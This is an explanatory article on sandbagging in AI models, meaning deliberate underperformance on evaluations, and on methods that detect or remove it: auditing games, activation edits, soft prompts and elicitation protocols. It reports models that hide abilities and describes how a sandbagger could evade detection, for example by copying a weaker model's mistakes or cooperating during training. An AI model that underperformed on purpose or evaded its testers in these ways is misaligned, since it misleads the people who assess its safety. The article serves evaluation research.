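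Some models use what they know to score below chance when told to underperform. In Niyigaba and colleagues' experiments, Llama-3.3-70B scored 6.5% on a science test where guessing would give about 25%. Others underperform without using what they know. Given the same kind of instruction, the smaller Llama-3-8B mostly favoured certain answer positions, choosing option E 31.8% of the time and F 26.1%. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) treats this pattern as another possible warning sign, but notes that a sophisticated model could imitate a normal spread of answers.

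Greenblatt and colleagues' locked models should pass both checks, because they copy the mistakes of a real, weaker model.

### The auditing games

In the studies so far, the researchers knew which models were hiding an ability. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people could identify such models without being told. A red team of three or four people prepared five models, some of them locked, and a blue team of similar size had to say which were sandbagging and on which tasks.

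The red team also gave some models harmless quirks, such as switching languages while reasoning. The blue team could compare each model with a small trusted one, Llama-3.1-8B, but not with the other four. It had 160 person-hours to read the models' answers, try prompts and use probes, then another 80 in which it could also train the models.

The table gives the blue team's stated probability that each model was sandbagging.

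| Model | What it was | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | Sandbagged on many tasks | 25% | 96% |
| Oak | Sandbagged only on hacking challenges | 93% | 49% |
| Maple | Honest, but switched languages | 91% | 49% |
| Baobab | Honest, but phrased things oddly | 92% | 92% |
| Yew | Honest copy of the trusted model, padded to look larger | 95% | 95% |

The blue team classified one model correctly in the first phase and two in the second, while random guessing would average 2.5 per phase. After the first phase, the team wrote that "the only model that should be deployed is Cedar", which was one of the two sandbaggers. The team's percentages are probably more extreme than its real beliefs, because the rules for winning rewarded confidence.

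Reading the answers failed because Cedar made the kinds of mistakes a weaker model makes. The honest models also often looked suspicious. The blue team expected Yew to be more capable than the trusted model, so ordinary failures, such as repeating a failed command, seemed strange.

Prompting failed for a similar reason. The team tried sixteen system prompts, including irrelevant ones such as Bible verses, and looked for surprising improvements, but some honest models improved at least as much as Cedar.

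Probes trained to detect deception did better. Their scores were clearly higher on Cedar across many tasks, but they also reacted to other models' quirks, and the blue team didn't trust them enough to change its verdict. In an earlier trial game with simpler models, the team identified one of the two sandbaggers just by reading the answers, and accused none of the honest models.

### Removing sandbagging is easier than detecting it

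Fine-tuning on a single correct answer from the task being tested worked best. It brought out the full hidden performance of both sandbaggers, although the blue team ran out of time to try it on Oak's hacking challenges, so the researchers tested that after the game. Training on a different task helped with Cedar but not with Oak, which was hiding only one ability. Training the models to stop refusing harmful requests did not recover any of the hidden performance.

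The same fine-tuning also improved some honest models. Baobab gained 10 points on difficult science questions, so the blue team continued to suspect it. But the training example may have taught Baobab a new ability, or brought out one that the test had missed even though Baobab wasn't hiding it. In noughts and crosses, a model could clearly learn from the example, because the opponent always played the same way and the model could win by repeating the moves it had been shown.

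Oak's result has the same problem. The password raised its score on the hacking challenges by 13 points, but fine-tuning raised it by about 35, so the lock accounts for only part of the gain from fine-tuning. A tester who didn't have the password would have greatly overestimated how much Oak was sandbagging.

Taylor and colleagues conclude that developers should for now focus on removing any sandbagging through training. Developers who only need to know what a model can do don't have to work out why it scored badly at first. But they still need a way to detect sandbagging if they want to know whether the model is deceptive, and a higher score after fine-tuning is weak evidence that it was sandbagging.

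The study is too small to show how often a method would catch a sandbagger. It covers only ten models, counting the trial game, and one blue team. Cedar and Oak also came from the same original model, Llama-3.3-70B.

### Unlocking a model from the inside

Tan and colleagues looked for the point inside a model where sandbagging takes effect. They propose that early layers record, along one direction in the internal vectors, that the model should answer wrongly, and that a later layer uses this record when it settles on an answer. If so, correcting the record between those two points should restore the honest answer. Their edit to a vector $h$ is

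$$h' = h + (t^{*} - h^{\top}v)\,v$$

where $v$ is the direction that separates honest runs from sandbagging ones, and $t^{*}$ is the average position of honest runs along it. The edit changes only that position and leaves the rest of the vector alone.

One test used multiple-choice science questions and models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Editing one layer recovered most of the hidden ability in 28 of 33 cases, with a median recovery of 96% across all 33. Edits made after the model had settled on an answer came too late to work. On 15 circuit-broken models, the edit failed at every layer because many layers changed the whole vector at once.

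This is good evidence about how simple locks work, but it's less useful for finding unknown abilities. Calculating $v$ and $t^{*}$ required running 40 questions in both honest and sandbagging conditions. Running a password-locked model in the honest condition requires the password, and a tester who has the password can use it to unlock the hidden ability directly.

A second method stores the attention data that the password produces and replays it while the model answers. This fully unlocked even the circuit-broken models, which was guaranteed because Tan and colleagues prove that the replay gives the same answer as putting the password in the prompt. Surprisingly, a wrong password in the same format worked just as well. By the same proof, putting that wrong password in the prompt would also have unlocked the models, so the locks were much less specific than their designers intended.

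Niyigaba and colleagues developed a method that doesn't need the password. They started the model's reply for it and used its behaviour from there as a substitute for honest behaviour, then looked for attention heads that were less closely coordinated with their usual group when the model sandbagged. When they told Mistral-24B to underperform, switching off these heads raised its MMLU score from 24.3% to 53.0%, while switching off random heads made little difference. Training small adjustments to the identified heads worked better. On the password-locked models, though, the trained adjustments did no better than putting five solved examples in the prompt, which is far simpler.

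### Measuring how far away an ability is

Recovery measures how much ability a method brings back, but not how hard the ability was to reach. Nordby (2025), in *Soft Prompts for Evaluation*, proposes measuring that with soft prompts, which are trainable vectors like the ones Fu and colleagues placed in front of a VLM's prompt. Gradient descent adjusts the vectors to improve performance on a task. The distance to an ability is the smallest number of vectors that reaches a chosen level of performance:

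$$C(M,D,T) = \min\{\,n : L(M,D,n) \le T\,\}$$

Here $L$ is the error of model $M$ on data $D$ with $n$ vectors, and $T$ is the largest acceptable error.

Nordby mostly used small open models from the Pythia family. Four vectors were enough to make models of all three sizes tested repeat a single token almost perfectly. Repeating a string of nine tokens took many more, though some of the extra vectors may have been needed just to store the string. The models had already trained heavily on predicting ordinary text, and up to 64 vectors gave no real improvement on that task, as expected when a model has no hidden ability.

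The measure has two weaknesses. Each vector contains hundreds of numbers, so it can carry information about the task as well as reveal an ability. If the search misses a good set of vectors, the ability will seem further away than it is. None of Nordby's tasks used a locked model, which would have provided a known answer to check the distance against.

Fu and colleagues' vectors raised scores on visual tasks only slightly. By Nordby's measure, this means those abilities either were far from the ordinary prompt or could not be reached through the input.

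### Would real sandbaggers be harder to unlock?

Taylor and colleagues warn that locked models may be easier to unlock than models that sandbag for reasons of their own. A locked model follows a fixed rule, but a model with a goal might adapt to the tester's methods, for example by cooperating during training so that the training has nothing to correct. But a model that has to work out when to sandbag might also reveal its sandbagging in its written reasoning, as Mistral Large did.

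One experiment supports the concern about training. *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb during safety evaluations* (The Decoder) reports that researchers used a very weak supervisor to train sandbagging models and recovered 88% of their ability in mathematics and 99% in science. When the models could tell whether they were in training, recovery fell to 36% and 60%.

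Locked models also differ from models that underperform by accident, because they can already give strong answers once unlocked. The VLMs that Fu and colleagues fine-tuned on thousands of examples had no such answers to unlock. So even though a single example can unlock a locked model, we shouldn't expect one example to fix an ordinary failure of vision on that basis.

### What a multimodal version would need

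All of these tests used language models and text tasks. Researchers do not appear to have published a test in which they hide a model's known ability to understand images, audio or video and then try to recover it. So probably nobody has measured how well cropping, enlarging or attention masks recover a visual ability known to be present.

A multimodal version would have to hide an ability that depends on the picture, such as naming a shape or reading a dial, and leave the model's language skills intact. To separate gains in vision from gains in guessing, the tester would run the no-image control on the locked, unlocked and elicited models. If $V$ is the score with pictures minus the score without them, the recovery of visual ability is

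$$R_{\text{visual}} = \frac{V_{\text{elicited}} - V_{\text{locked}}}{V_{\text{unlocked}} - V_{\text{locked}}}$$

Suppose a model scores 80% with pictures when unlocked and 40% when locked, and 30% without pictures in both cases. After fine-tuning, the locked model scores 70% with pictures and 60% without. Ordinary recovery is 75%, because fine-tuning restored 30 of the 40 points lost with pictures. Visual recovery is zero, because pictures still add only 10 points, as they did before fine-tuning, compared with 50 in the unlocked model.

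The test would also need a control model that lacks only the hidden ability, and invented names would make one easy to train. Researchers could teach one copy of a VLM arbitrary names for squiggles, as Shahgir and colleagues did, and then lock it. The control copy would get the same amount of training on different pictures, so it would never learn the names. A method that reveals the names rather than teaching them should recover them only from the locked copy.

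Speech or video clips could replace the squiggles. For an image generator, the hidden ability would be drawing something, such as an invented object, and the tester would score the pictures. This would test whether exaggerated prompts and latent interventions can recover a known hidden drawing ability, and whether they fail on a generator that never learned it.

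## How to run an elicitation protocol for a multimodal model

Evaluators don't yet know which elicitation method works best on images, so they have to try several. The order in which they try them, the budget and the questions they use then affect what the scores mean.

Published guidance covers most of the procedure. METR (2024) wrote guidelines for eliciting capabilities from AI agents, which it described as informed guesses it had not yet tested. The UK's AI Security Institute outlined its own teams' practices in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*. The latest guidance is *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), by the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It builds on draft practices that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced in *Towards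 Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. None of this guidance covers images in detail, so the steps for images have to come from experiments on cropping, image format and missing images.

### The capability and the user

Evaluators start by writing down the capability they want to measure. For a test of chart reading, they have to decide whether the model must find the relevant part of the chart itself, and whether it may measure a curve with code instead of estimating it from the image. If they decide this after seeing the scores, they can choose whichever definition suits the result.

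Evaluators also specify the kind of user whose effort they are imitating. Someone with a chatbot subscription can reword a question or crop a picture, while someone who has downloaded a model's weights can fine-tune it. The AI Security Institute points out that malicious users differ in elicitation skill, subject knowledge and computing power. METR aims to imitate a fairly strong user, partly because someone might steal a model or modify it from inside the company, and partly because a popular model's users will try many approaches.

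A team that stands in for a user can only address what a person could get out of a model. *When does capability elicitation bound risk* distinguishes this from the question of whether inputs in ordinary use might unlock dangerous behaviour that nobody was seeking.

For comparisons between models, the International Network recommends always scoring answers the same way, but it allows different prompts when the comparison is about capability. A prompt that suits one model may work badly on another. For example, GPT-4o and InternVL2.5-38B ranked in the opposite order when each was given its best instruction instead of the plainest one.

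### A budget and a written plan

The budget limits money, working hours, attempts per question, access to the model and sometimes the number of solved examples. In the auditing game, Taylor and colleagues let the blue team train on at most sixteen examples per evaluation, to imitate evaluators who could write only a few by hand. The budget can matter as much as the choice of model. The AI Security Institute cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would.

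Evaluators then write down which methods they will try, when they will stop and how they will analyse the results. In *PREP-Eval*, Carro, Burnell and colleagues (2026) propose registering such a plan before the evaluation and reporting any departures from it, as medical researchers do for clinical trials. Developers have an incentive to report flattering scores, and a registered plan makes selective reporting easier to spot.

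A low score on a test of dangerous abilities makes a model look safer, so METR advises evaluators never to use their discretion over excluding or repeating runs to lower the total. If the score falls substantially after such exclusions, METR treats this as evidence that someone is gaming the evaluation.

The plan also divides the questions into three sets. As a starting point, the International Network suggests 2 to 5 questions for exploring how the model behaves, 70–80% for tuning the protocol and 20–30% for the final score, with no overlap. It adds that the absolute number of tuning questions matters more than the percentage. In visual tests, several questions often share a picture. Evaluators should keep all of a picture's questions in the same set, or the final set will contain pictures they have already used for tuning.

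### The standard run and the first failures

A short run on the exploratory questions can catch technical faults before they affect thousands of answers. The International Network recommends comparing the run's results with published scores, because a provider may serve a degraded version of a model. For image questions, evaluators should also check the size of the images the model receives.

Evaluators then run the standard protocol on the tuning set, with and without the images. This gives a baseline for later changes and shows how much of the score depends on the images. Both runs should use the same prompt, because adding an instruction to guess can lower a model's score.

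Reading the failures shows what to try next. METR sorts them into three types:

- *Spurious* failures have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. METR's examples include refusals and software that cuts off the instructions. A service that rejects a large photograph would also belong here.
- *Real* failures have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a technical concept. A model that misreads a curve even at full size would be a visual example.
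- *Tradeoffs* have a fix that helps on some tasks and may hurt on others. Tiling might help with small print and make it harder to compare distant parts of a picture.

A behavioural failure should count as spurious only if it recurs, mostly in the same direction, and an attentive non-specialist could spot and correct it.

METR and the International Network differ on how to handle spurious failures in the final test. METR lets evaluators fix the fault and run the task again, patch it and continue, or count the run as a success. It acknowledges that this can overestimate a model's capabilities if evaluators wrongly label failures as spurious. The International Network reserves the final set for a protocol that is already complete. For questions about pictures, a reasonable compromise is to rerun a question under every protocol if its file failed to load, and never to count an unanswered question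 as correct.

### Cheap changes before expensive ones

Rewording a question takes little work and reveals almost nothing about the answer, so if the model then does better, it probably already had the ability. Fine-tuning takes more work and may teach the model the ability. Trying the easier methods first shows how much of the performance gap closes without fine-tuning.

**Wording and image format.** Evaluators can give the model room to reason, turn on its thinking mode, send the picture in full-size tiles, or enlarge the text in it. They should also decide in advance to test some combinations of changes, because changes that fail alone can work together. Thinking and an instruction did so for Qwen3.5-35B-A3B on the shape puzzles of Xue and colleagues.

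The next step is to give the model a cropping tool and a workspace for running code, if the imagined user would have them. Tools give the model new ways to cheat, such as finding the data behind a chart online. The International Network advises switching off internet access unless the task needs it. NIST warns that spot checks can miss rare cheating and suggests using AI tools to search the full records.

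Evaluators should say how many attempts they allow and who picks the final answer. Princeton University researchers, in their *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), recommend running each task several times, which shows whether a model always fails the same tasks or fails unpredictably.

Solved examples should come from outside the questions used for scoring. Xue and colleagues drew examples and test questions from separate pools, and planned three different selections of examples for each task so that one lucky selection would not decide the result. Examples can also reveal which answers are common, so each new set of examples needs its own run without images.

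**Fine-tuning.** METR recommends at least basic fine-tuning, so that a model follows instructions and uses its tools properly. The International Network writes for outside evaluators and concentrates on prompts and settings, which evaluators can change without access to the weights. Evaluators who fine-tune a model need to repeat the no-image control afterward. If possible, they should also give the same training to a model that lacks the ability.

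Evaluators with access to the weights can use a probe on the model's internals to judge whether more elicitation effort is worthwhile, then try latent interventions if the budget allows.

### Why the best of ten prompts looks too good

Suppose an evaluator tries ten prompts on the same model, and the model's true accuracy is 50% with every one of them. The evaluator scores each on 100 questions. The standard error, which is the typical size of the error due to chance, is

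$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{100}} = 0.05$$

or 5 percentage points. Some prompts will score above 50% by luck and others below. If the errors are independent, the highest of ten will on average be about 1.54 standard errors above the truth:

$$50 + 1.54 \times 5 \approx 58\%$$

If an evaluator tests ten prompts on 100 questions each, and the model's true accuracy is 50% with every prompt, the best score will average about 58% by chance. If the standard prompt scores 50%, the evaluator will then report an elicitation gap of about 8 points when the true gap is zero. Trying more prompts increases this error. The best of 100 would average about 62.5%, which matters when evaluators have a language model write and test prompts automatically. Using more questions reduces the error, and with 400 per prompt, the best of ten would average about 54%.

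In practice, evaluators usually give every prompt the same questions, and a question that is easy with one prompt tends to be easy with the others. The scores then rise and fall together, which leaves less room for one to stand out. If $\rho$ is the correlation between any two prompts' errors, the expected best score is

$$50 + 1.54 \times 5\sqrt{1-\rho}$$

At a correlation of 0.5, this is about 55.4%. The bias disappears only if the errors are perfectly correlated, so that every prompt gets the same score.

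A held-out set removes the bias. The evaluator chooses the winning prompt on the tuning questions, then scores it once on questions that weren't used to choose it. The luck that raised its tuning score doesn't carry over, so its expected score on the new questions is 50%. The evaluator also has to score the standard prompt on the new questions, so that the gap between the prompts is measured on the same set.

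The held-out score is a fair estimate of the model's performance with the chosen prompt. Another prompt may be better, so on average this score will match or understate the model's true best within the budget, whereas the score it replaces tends to overstate it.

This works only if the evaluator uses the final set once. If they adjust the prompt after a disappointing result, the final set becomes more tuning data. Such reuse is harder when somebody else controls the set. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*, a NIST testing programme that keeps its data hidden from developers is starting with vision-language models.

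Small tests are hard to split between tuning and final scoring. A quarter of a 100-question test is 25 questions, which gives a standard error of 10 percentage points at 50% accuracy. Expert-written tests, such as Chartography, often have about 100 questions. METR assumes in its guidelines that evaluators have a separate suite of tasks for tuning. Evaluators who can find similar questions elsewhere can tune on those and keep the whole expert test for the final score.

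### When to stop

If evaluators stop as soon as they like the score, the result depends on what they hoped to find. METR's stopping rule requires them first to address every spurious failure they find while tuning. They can then stop once they have addressed all the major types of failure or, if new types keep appearing, the five most important causes.

This rule relies on judgement about what counts as a type. A numerical rule is easier for outsiders to check. For example, evaluators could stop when the budget runs out or when four planned changes in a row add less than two points each on the tuning set. Such a rule should apply only after they have tried the planned combinations.

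A larger gain on the tuning questions than on the final ones suggests overfitting, meaning the protocol is too specific to the questions it was tuned on. METR recommends also testing a less heavily tuned version to see whether the extra tuning lowered the final score.

### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, evaluators have a chart-reading test with 2,000 questions, each about a different chart. They are imitating an analyst who can use a commercial model with tools but can't fine-tune it. They limit themselves to $2,000 and 40 working hours. They put 5 questions in the exploratory set, 1,495 in the tuning set and 500 in the final set.

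They plan five protocols, each adding something to the one before. To avoid rewarding better guessing, they decide in advance to choose the protocol with the largest difference between its scores with and without the charts. These are the results on the tuning set:

| Protocol | With charts | Without charts | Difference in points | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard: shrunken chart, answer only | 42% | 18% | 24 | $0.01 |
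| Add room to reason | 51% | 22% | 29 | $0.03 |
| Add full-size tiles | 60% | 22% | 38 | $0.05 |
| Add cropping and code | 71% | 22% | 49 | $0.20 |
| Add eight solved examples | 72% | 27% | 45 | $0.25 |

The solved examples produce the highest score with charts, but they raise the score without charts by more, so the evaluators choose the fourth protocol. They run both it and the standard protocol on the final set. With charts, the model answers 205 of the 500 questions correctly (41%) under the standard protocol and 345 (69%) under the fourth. Without charts, the scores are 18% and 21%. All the runs cost about $1,800 in total.

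The measured elicitation gap is 69 − 41 = 28 points. Because both protocols answered the same questions, its uncertainty depends on the questions where they disagreed. Suppose only the chosen protocol was right on $b = 165$ questions and only the standard one on $c = 25$. With $n = 500$, the standard error of the gap is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{n}} = \frac{1}{500}\sqrt{190 - 39.2} \approx 0.025$$

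or 2.5 points, which gives a 95% interval of about 23 to 33 points. Treating the two scores as if they came from different questions would give a standard error of 3.0 points and a wider interval than necessary.

The score without charts rose by 3 points, so 25 of the 28 points depended on seeing the charts. This 25-point estimate is less certain than the 28-point gain because it combines four scores. If the gains with and without charts are unrelated from question to question, its interval is roughly 19 to 31 points.

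These intervals describe how the result might change with other questions of the same kind. In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, NIST (2026) distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy across all similar questions. For the fixed set, the only uncertainty comes from the model answering differently on different runs, and more runs can make it arbitrarily small. Accuracy across all similar questions is also uncertain because only these 500 questions were tested, and more runs can't remove that uncertainty.

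The evaluators could defend this summary: "On 500 new questions, giving the model room to reason and full-size charts, and letting it crop images and use code, raised its score from 41% to 69%, a gain of 28 points (95% interval 23 to 33). About 25 of those points depended on seeing the charts. We spent $1,800 and 40 hours, did not fine-tune the model, and cannot rule out a higher score."

The 25-point difference in scores does not measure how much information the model overlooked in the shrunken charts, because the full-size charts contained more detail.

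### Costs, access and failed searches

The methods an evaluator can use often depend on their access to the model. Nordby's soft prompts, for example, require the model's weights and a way to calculate how each input vector affects the error. Small models can be tested on modest hardware, and Nordby ran every experiment on one consumer graphics card. Larger models cost more to train, and good examples can be expensive for a model of any size if only an expert can write them.

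Nordby prefers soft prompts to methods that change the model's internal workings, which may add an ability that no input could have brought out. Gains from fine-tuning raise the same concern, but evaluators can still report them as what a user with the same training examples could achieve, which is often what matters for risk.

A failed search is harder to interpret than a successful one. If a model gets none of 300 questions right under one protocol, and the questions are a fair sample, evaluators can be 95% confident that its success rate under that protocol is below about 1%. This limit doesn't apply to protocols they didn't try, however many questions they add.

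Evaluators can make a negative result more informative by showing that their search can succeed. METR recommends running the whole procedure on a well-understood reference model and suggests a password-locked model as a further check. It also asks evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically. Another team can then test this claim by trying to beat the score.

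### What a published result should include

A reader can judge a claim about an elicitation gap, or about a missing ability, if the published result includes:

1. A definition of the capability, and a description of the user whose effort the evaluators imitated.
2. The budget they set and what they spent, including hours, attempts per question and access to the model.
3. The model's version and provider, its reasoning effort, and whether its safeguards were on.
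4. The size and format of the images that reached the model, as far as the evaluators could tell.
5. Every protocol they tried, including the ones that failed.
6. How they divided the questions, with confirmation that no picture appears in more than one set.
7. Final-set scores for the standard and chosen protocols, both with and without images.
8. The gap with its interval, and whether the interval applies to these questions or to all similar ones.
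9. How they scored refusals, crashes and rejected files, and how well any automatic grader agreed with people on a sample.
10. For fine-tuning, the number and source of the examples, and the result of a control for teaching.
11. The stopping rule, the date they registered the plan, and any departures from it.
12. For a negative result, the methods they did not try and evidence that the same search can find a hidden ability in another model.

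## What missed capabilities mean for dangerous-capability evaluations

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could materially help someone cause serious harm, such as by making a biological weapon or breaking into a computer network. If the model does badly, its developer can argue that it is safe to release because it could not provide that help even if someone removed its safeguards. This inability argument relies on the poor result as evidence that the model lacks the ability, so it can fail if the evaluation missed a hidden capability.

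### From a low score to a safe model

OpenAI used this argument when it released gpt-oss-120b, an open language model, in 2025. OpenAI rates a model's capability as High if the model could significantly increase the risk of severe harm, and it chose tests that a model at that level should be able to pass. In one test, a model has to break into simulated computer networks. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that no model completed any of the five scenarios unaided. From this and other tests, OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss-120b was below High in cybersecurity.

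In the same document, OpenAI notes that its hacking scores are probably lower bounds, because better elicitation could raise them substantially. A lower bound can confirm that a model has crossed a danger threshold but can't rule that out.

Suppose that a score of $\tau$ marks the point of danger. The inability argument needs the model's capability within an attacker's budget, $C_B(m)$, to be below $\tau$. Since capability is the standard score plus the elicitation gap, the argument holds only if

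$$G_B(m) < \tau - S(m,p_0)$$

Evaluators can calculate the safety margin on the right-hand side, but they have only a minimum for the gap on the left. If the threshold is 60% and the model scores 35%, the margin is 25 points. Some gaps on harmless visual tests have been larger. For example, tools added 58 points to Claude Opus 4.8's score on Chartography. The gap may be different on a test of dangerous abilities, but a 25-point margin doesn't guarantee that the model's true ability is below the threshold.

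What a model can do for an attacker depends on how many attempts the attacker can make, so dangerous-capability evaluations have to use the attacker's number of attempts rather than the evaluator's. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of a set of professional hacking challenges. They think this many attempts could be practical for someone searching public code for weaknesses on their own computer, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

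### How much weight the argument carries

Inability arguments also matter for misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developer did not intend. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) begins its case on this risk by claiming that the company's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, which a model would need to do harm unnoticed. Anthropic lists among the limitations that these capabilities may be stronger than it believes. It rated the overall risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

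METR's reviewers agreed with this rating as their best guess, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). If Anthropic's tests had missed an important capability, METR would lose its main reason for agreeing. The reviewers also called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal version of the report.

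As models improve, developers run out of tests that the models fail. In February 2026, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Its models had already reached the top of most of its autonomy tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff, as METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* describes. In its original review, METR (2026) accepted the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate. It criticised the survey's size and wording, and found that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a negative one.

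METR based its agreement on later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that the model had automated research in any key field. Public use is a form of elicitation because many people try many methods over several months. A lack of reports is weaker evidence about weapons, since safeguards block many attempts and anyone who succeeded would have reason to hide it.

Even very hard tasks may fail to show the limit of a model's capabilities. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not set an upper bound. It relied partly on the trend across earlier models to judge that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. By November, METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research in July (*Review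 of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). It still agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.

These assessments mostly concern software and research. An inability argument is harder to make about visual work, where the model can also fail because of the image's size or format, or because it has no way to zoom in.

### A virology test full of pictures

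Problems in a virology laboratory are often visible, such as dying cells or an unexpected band on a gel. The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) measures whether a model can help with such problems. SecureBio, a non-profit organisation, built the test with 68 virologists and describes the process in *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*. The virologists contributed more than 500 questions drawn from their own laboratory work, and other experts reviewed each question without knowing who had written it. SecureBio then dropped any that non-experts could answer by searching the web, which left 322 questions, 221 of them with an image.

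The test covers standard methods, some of which could also help someone misuse a virus. It leaves out material that SecureBio judged too hazardous, so a high score shows relevant knowledge but not the ability to make a weapon.

OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8% on the whole test, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%. Virologists averaged 22.1% on questions that SecureBio had matched to their specialities, and o3 outscored 94% of them on the same questions. SecureBio suggests that the models did well because each answer represents a consensus among several experts, and models may have learned that consensus from their training data better than any one expert knows it.

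In the format that SecureBio recommends, each question has between four and ten statements, and the model has to select all the true ones and none of the false ones. If $S_i$ is the correct set for question $i$ and $\hat{S}_i$ is the set the model chose, then over $N$ questions

$$\text{Accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[\hat{S}_i = S_i]$$

where the term in the sum is 1 if the two sets match and 0 otherwise. Guessing rarely works, because even four statements allow 16 possible selections. The rule also gives no credit for partial knowledge. A model that judged each of six statements correctly 90% of the time would get only about 53% of the questions right, if its mistakes were independent. A score near 50% can therefore reflect quite detailed knowledge.

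Published figures for this test differ because it has several versions. OpenAI used an earlier set of 350 SecureBio questions, which it called Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology. Wallace and colleagues describe the VCT as an updated version of that test. SecureBio released a second version of the VCT in July 2026.

| Version | Questions | With images | Text only | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
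| Multimodal Troubleshooting Virology | 350 | not stated | not stated | 40% |
| VCT, original | 322 | 221 | 101 | 22.1% |
| VCT-V2, July 2026 | 279 | 172 | 107 | 21.1% (text questions only) |

The July version has fewer questions overall but more without images, so it is not just a shortened copy. The human scores also differ too much for results on the 350 questions and the original VCT to be interchangeable.

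Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the most recent scores, for 13 open models on the 107 text questions in the July version. GLM-5.2 led with 56.4%, followed by Inkling 1T with 55.5%. Reflection's own model, Beam, scored 52%. The leading open models scored more than twice as high as the experts. These results don't show how much models have improved since o3, because o3's 43.8% came from an older version and included questions with images.

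A small formatting fault could have lowered the scores. The instructions specified the answer format "$LETTERS", and some models copied the dollar sign, so the scoring program treated clear answers as missing. Reflection AI removed the sign before marking. It still counts refusals as wrong answers, so the scores can understate the virology knowledge of a model that refuses questions.

### Leaving out the images

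Wallace and colleagues used only the 101 text questions because gpt-oss cannot take images. That was the right choice for a text-only model, but they gave the same 101 questions to every other model, including o3, which can take images. The comparison was fair for knowledge that can be put into words. However, it excluded the questions with images, which made up more than two thirds of the original test and required an ability that o3 had and gpt-oss lacked entirely.

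Justen's 2025 comparison of 27 language models on biology tests also used only the VCT's text questions. Reflection AI excluded the 172 image questions for all 13 models and warned that its results should not be taken as performance on the full test. If any of those models accept images, their scores do not measure their visual ability.

Meta's *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), which covers a 32-billion-parameter model for writing and reasoning about code, also excludes multimodal tasks. This doesn't affect the findings about that model, which is a text model. But one of the models Meta compared it with, Llama 4 Maverick, accepts images, so the tests may understate what people could already do with open models.

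A VLM might do worse on the missing questions because it misreads a gel, or just as well because the text reveals the answer. OpenAI's results on the 350-question set raise the second possibility, since all the models it reported, including the text-only gpt-oss, scored above the human average of 40%. OpenAI's description of the test does not explain how gpt-oss handled the images. If the model answered without them, many of the questions did not require vision, as Asadi and colleagues found in other medical tests. Someone may instead have removed the questions with images or described the images in words.

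OpenAI counts gpt-oss's lack of vision as a limit on its use in laboratory work that depends on looking at things. A user could partly get around this by having a second model describe a photograph and passing the description to gpt-oss, much as Kukreja and colleagues had VLMs answer from their own descriptions. A thorough assessment of a text-only model would therefore include tests where it receives another model's descriptions of images.

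Text questions can't test every dangerous ability. Working out where someone took a photograph requires the photograph, and imitating a person's voice requires producing sound. A model could appear safe on every text test and still have either ability.

### Training a model to do harm, in order to measure it

Anyone who downloads an open model can train it further, so a test of the released version may be a poor guide to what an attacker could do. Wallace and colleagues therefore tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could before OpenAI released it. They imagined an attacker who had technical skill, relevant data and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not train a comparable model from scratch.

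They first used reinforcement learning to reward gpt-oss for complying with unsafe requests, which reduced refusals to nearly 0%. For biology, they also trained it to use a web browser and gave it questions from several biology datasets. The model was weakest at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, so they had o3 insert errors into published procedures and trained gpt-oss to spot them.

The effect was greatest on a set of long-form questions about biological threats. The released model scored 0% because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned model beat the expert baseline of about 20%. A tester who relied on the first score would have concluded that the model knew nothing about the subject. Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to removing refusals and using the browser. Because the browser supplies information, only part of the gain comes from knowledge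 the model already had.

Even after this training, gpt-oss scored lower than o3 on all but one of OpenAI's own biology tests, where it was one point ahead. On SecureBio's tests, it performed about as well as o3. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High, so it concluded that the most dangerous version of gpt-oss was below High too. This is a much better inability argument than one based on the released model, because it includes a serious attempt to bring out capabilities that the released model might not show.

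The result still depends on how well the attempt worked. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they had little training data, used simple tools and did not add back the biology data that OpenAI had filtered out of the model's original training. Taking the most common answer from several attempts made no difference in biology, and fine-tuning hardly improved the model's hacking. These results suggest that few easy gains remained, but they don't rule out a better method.

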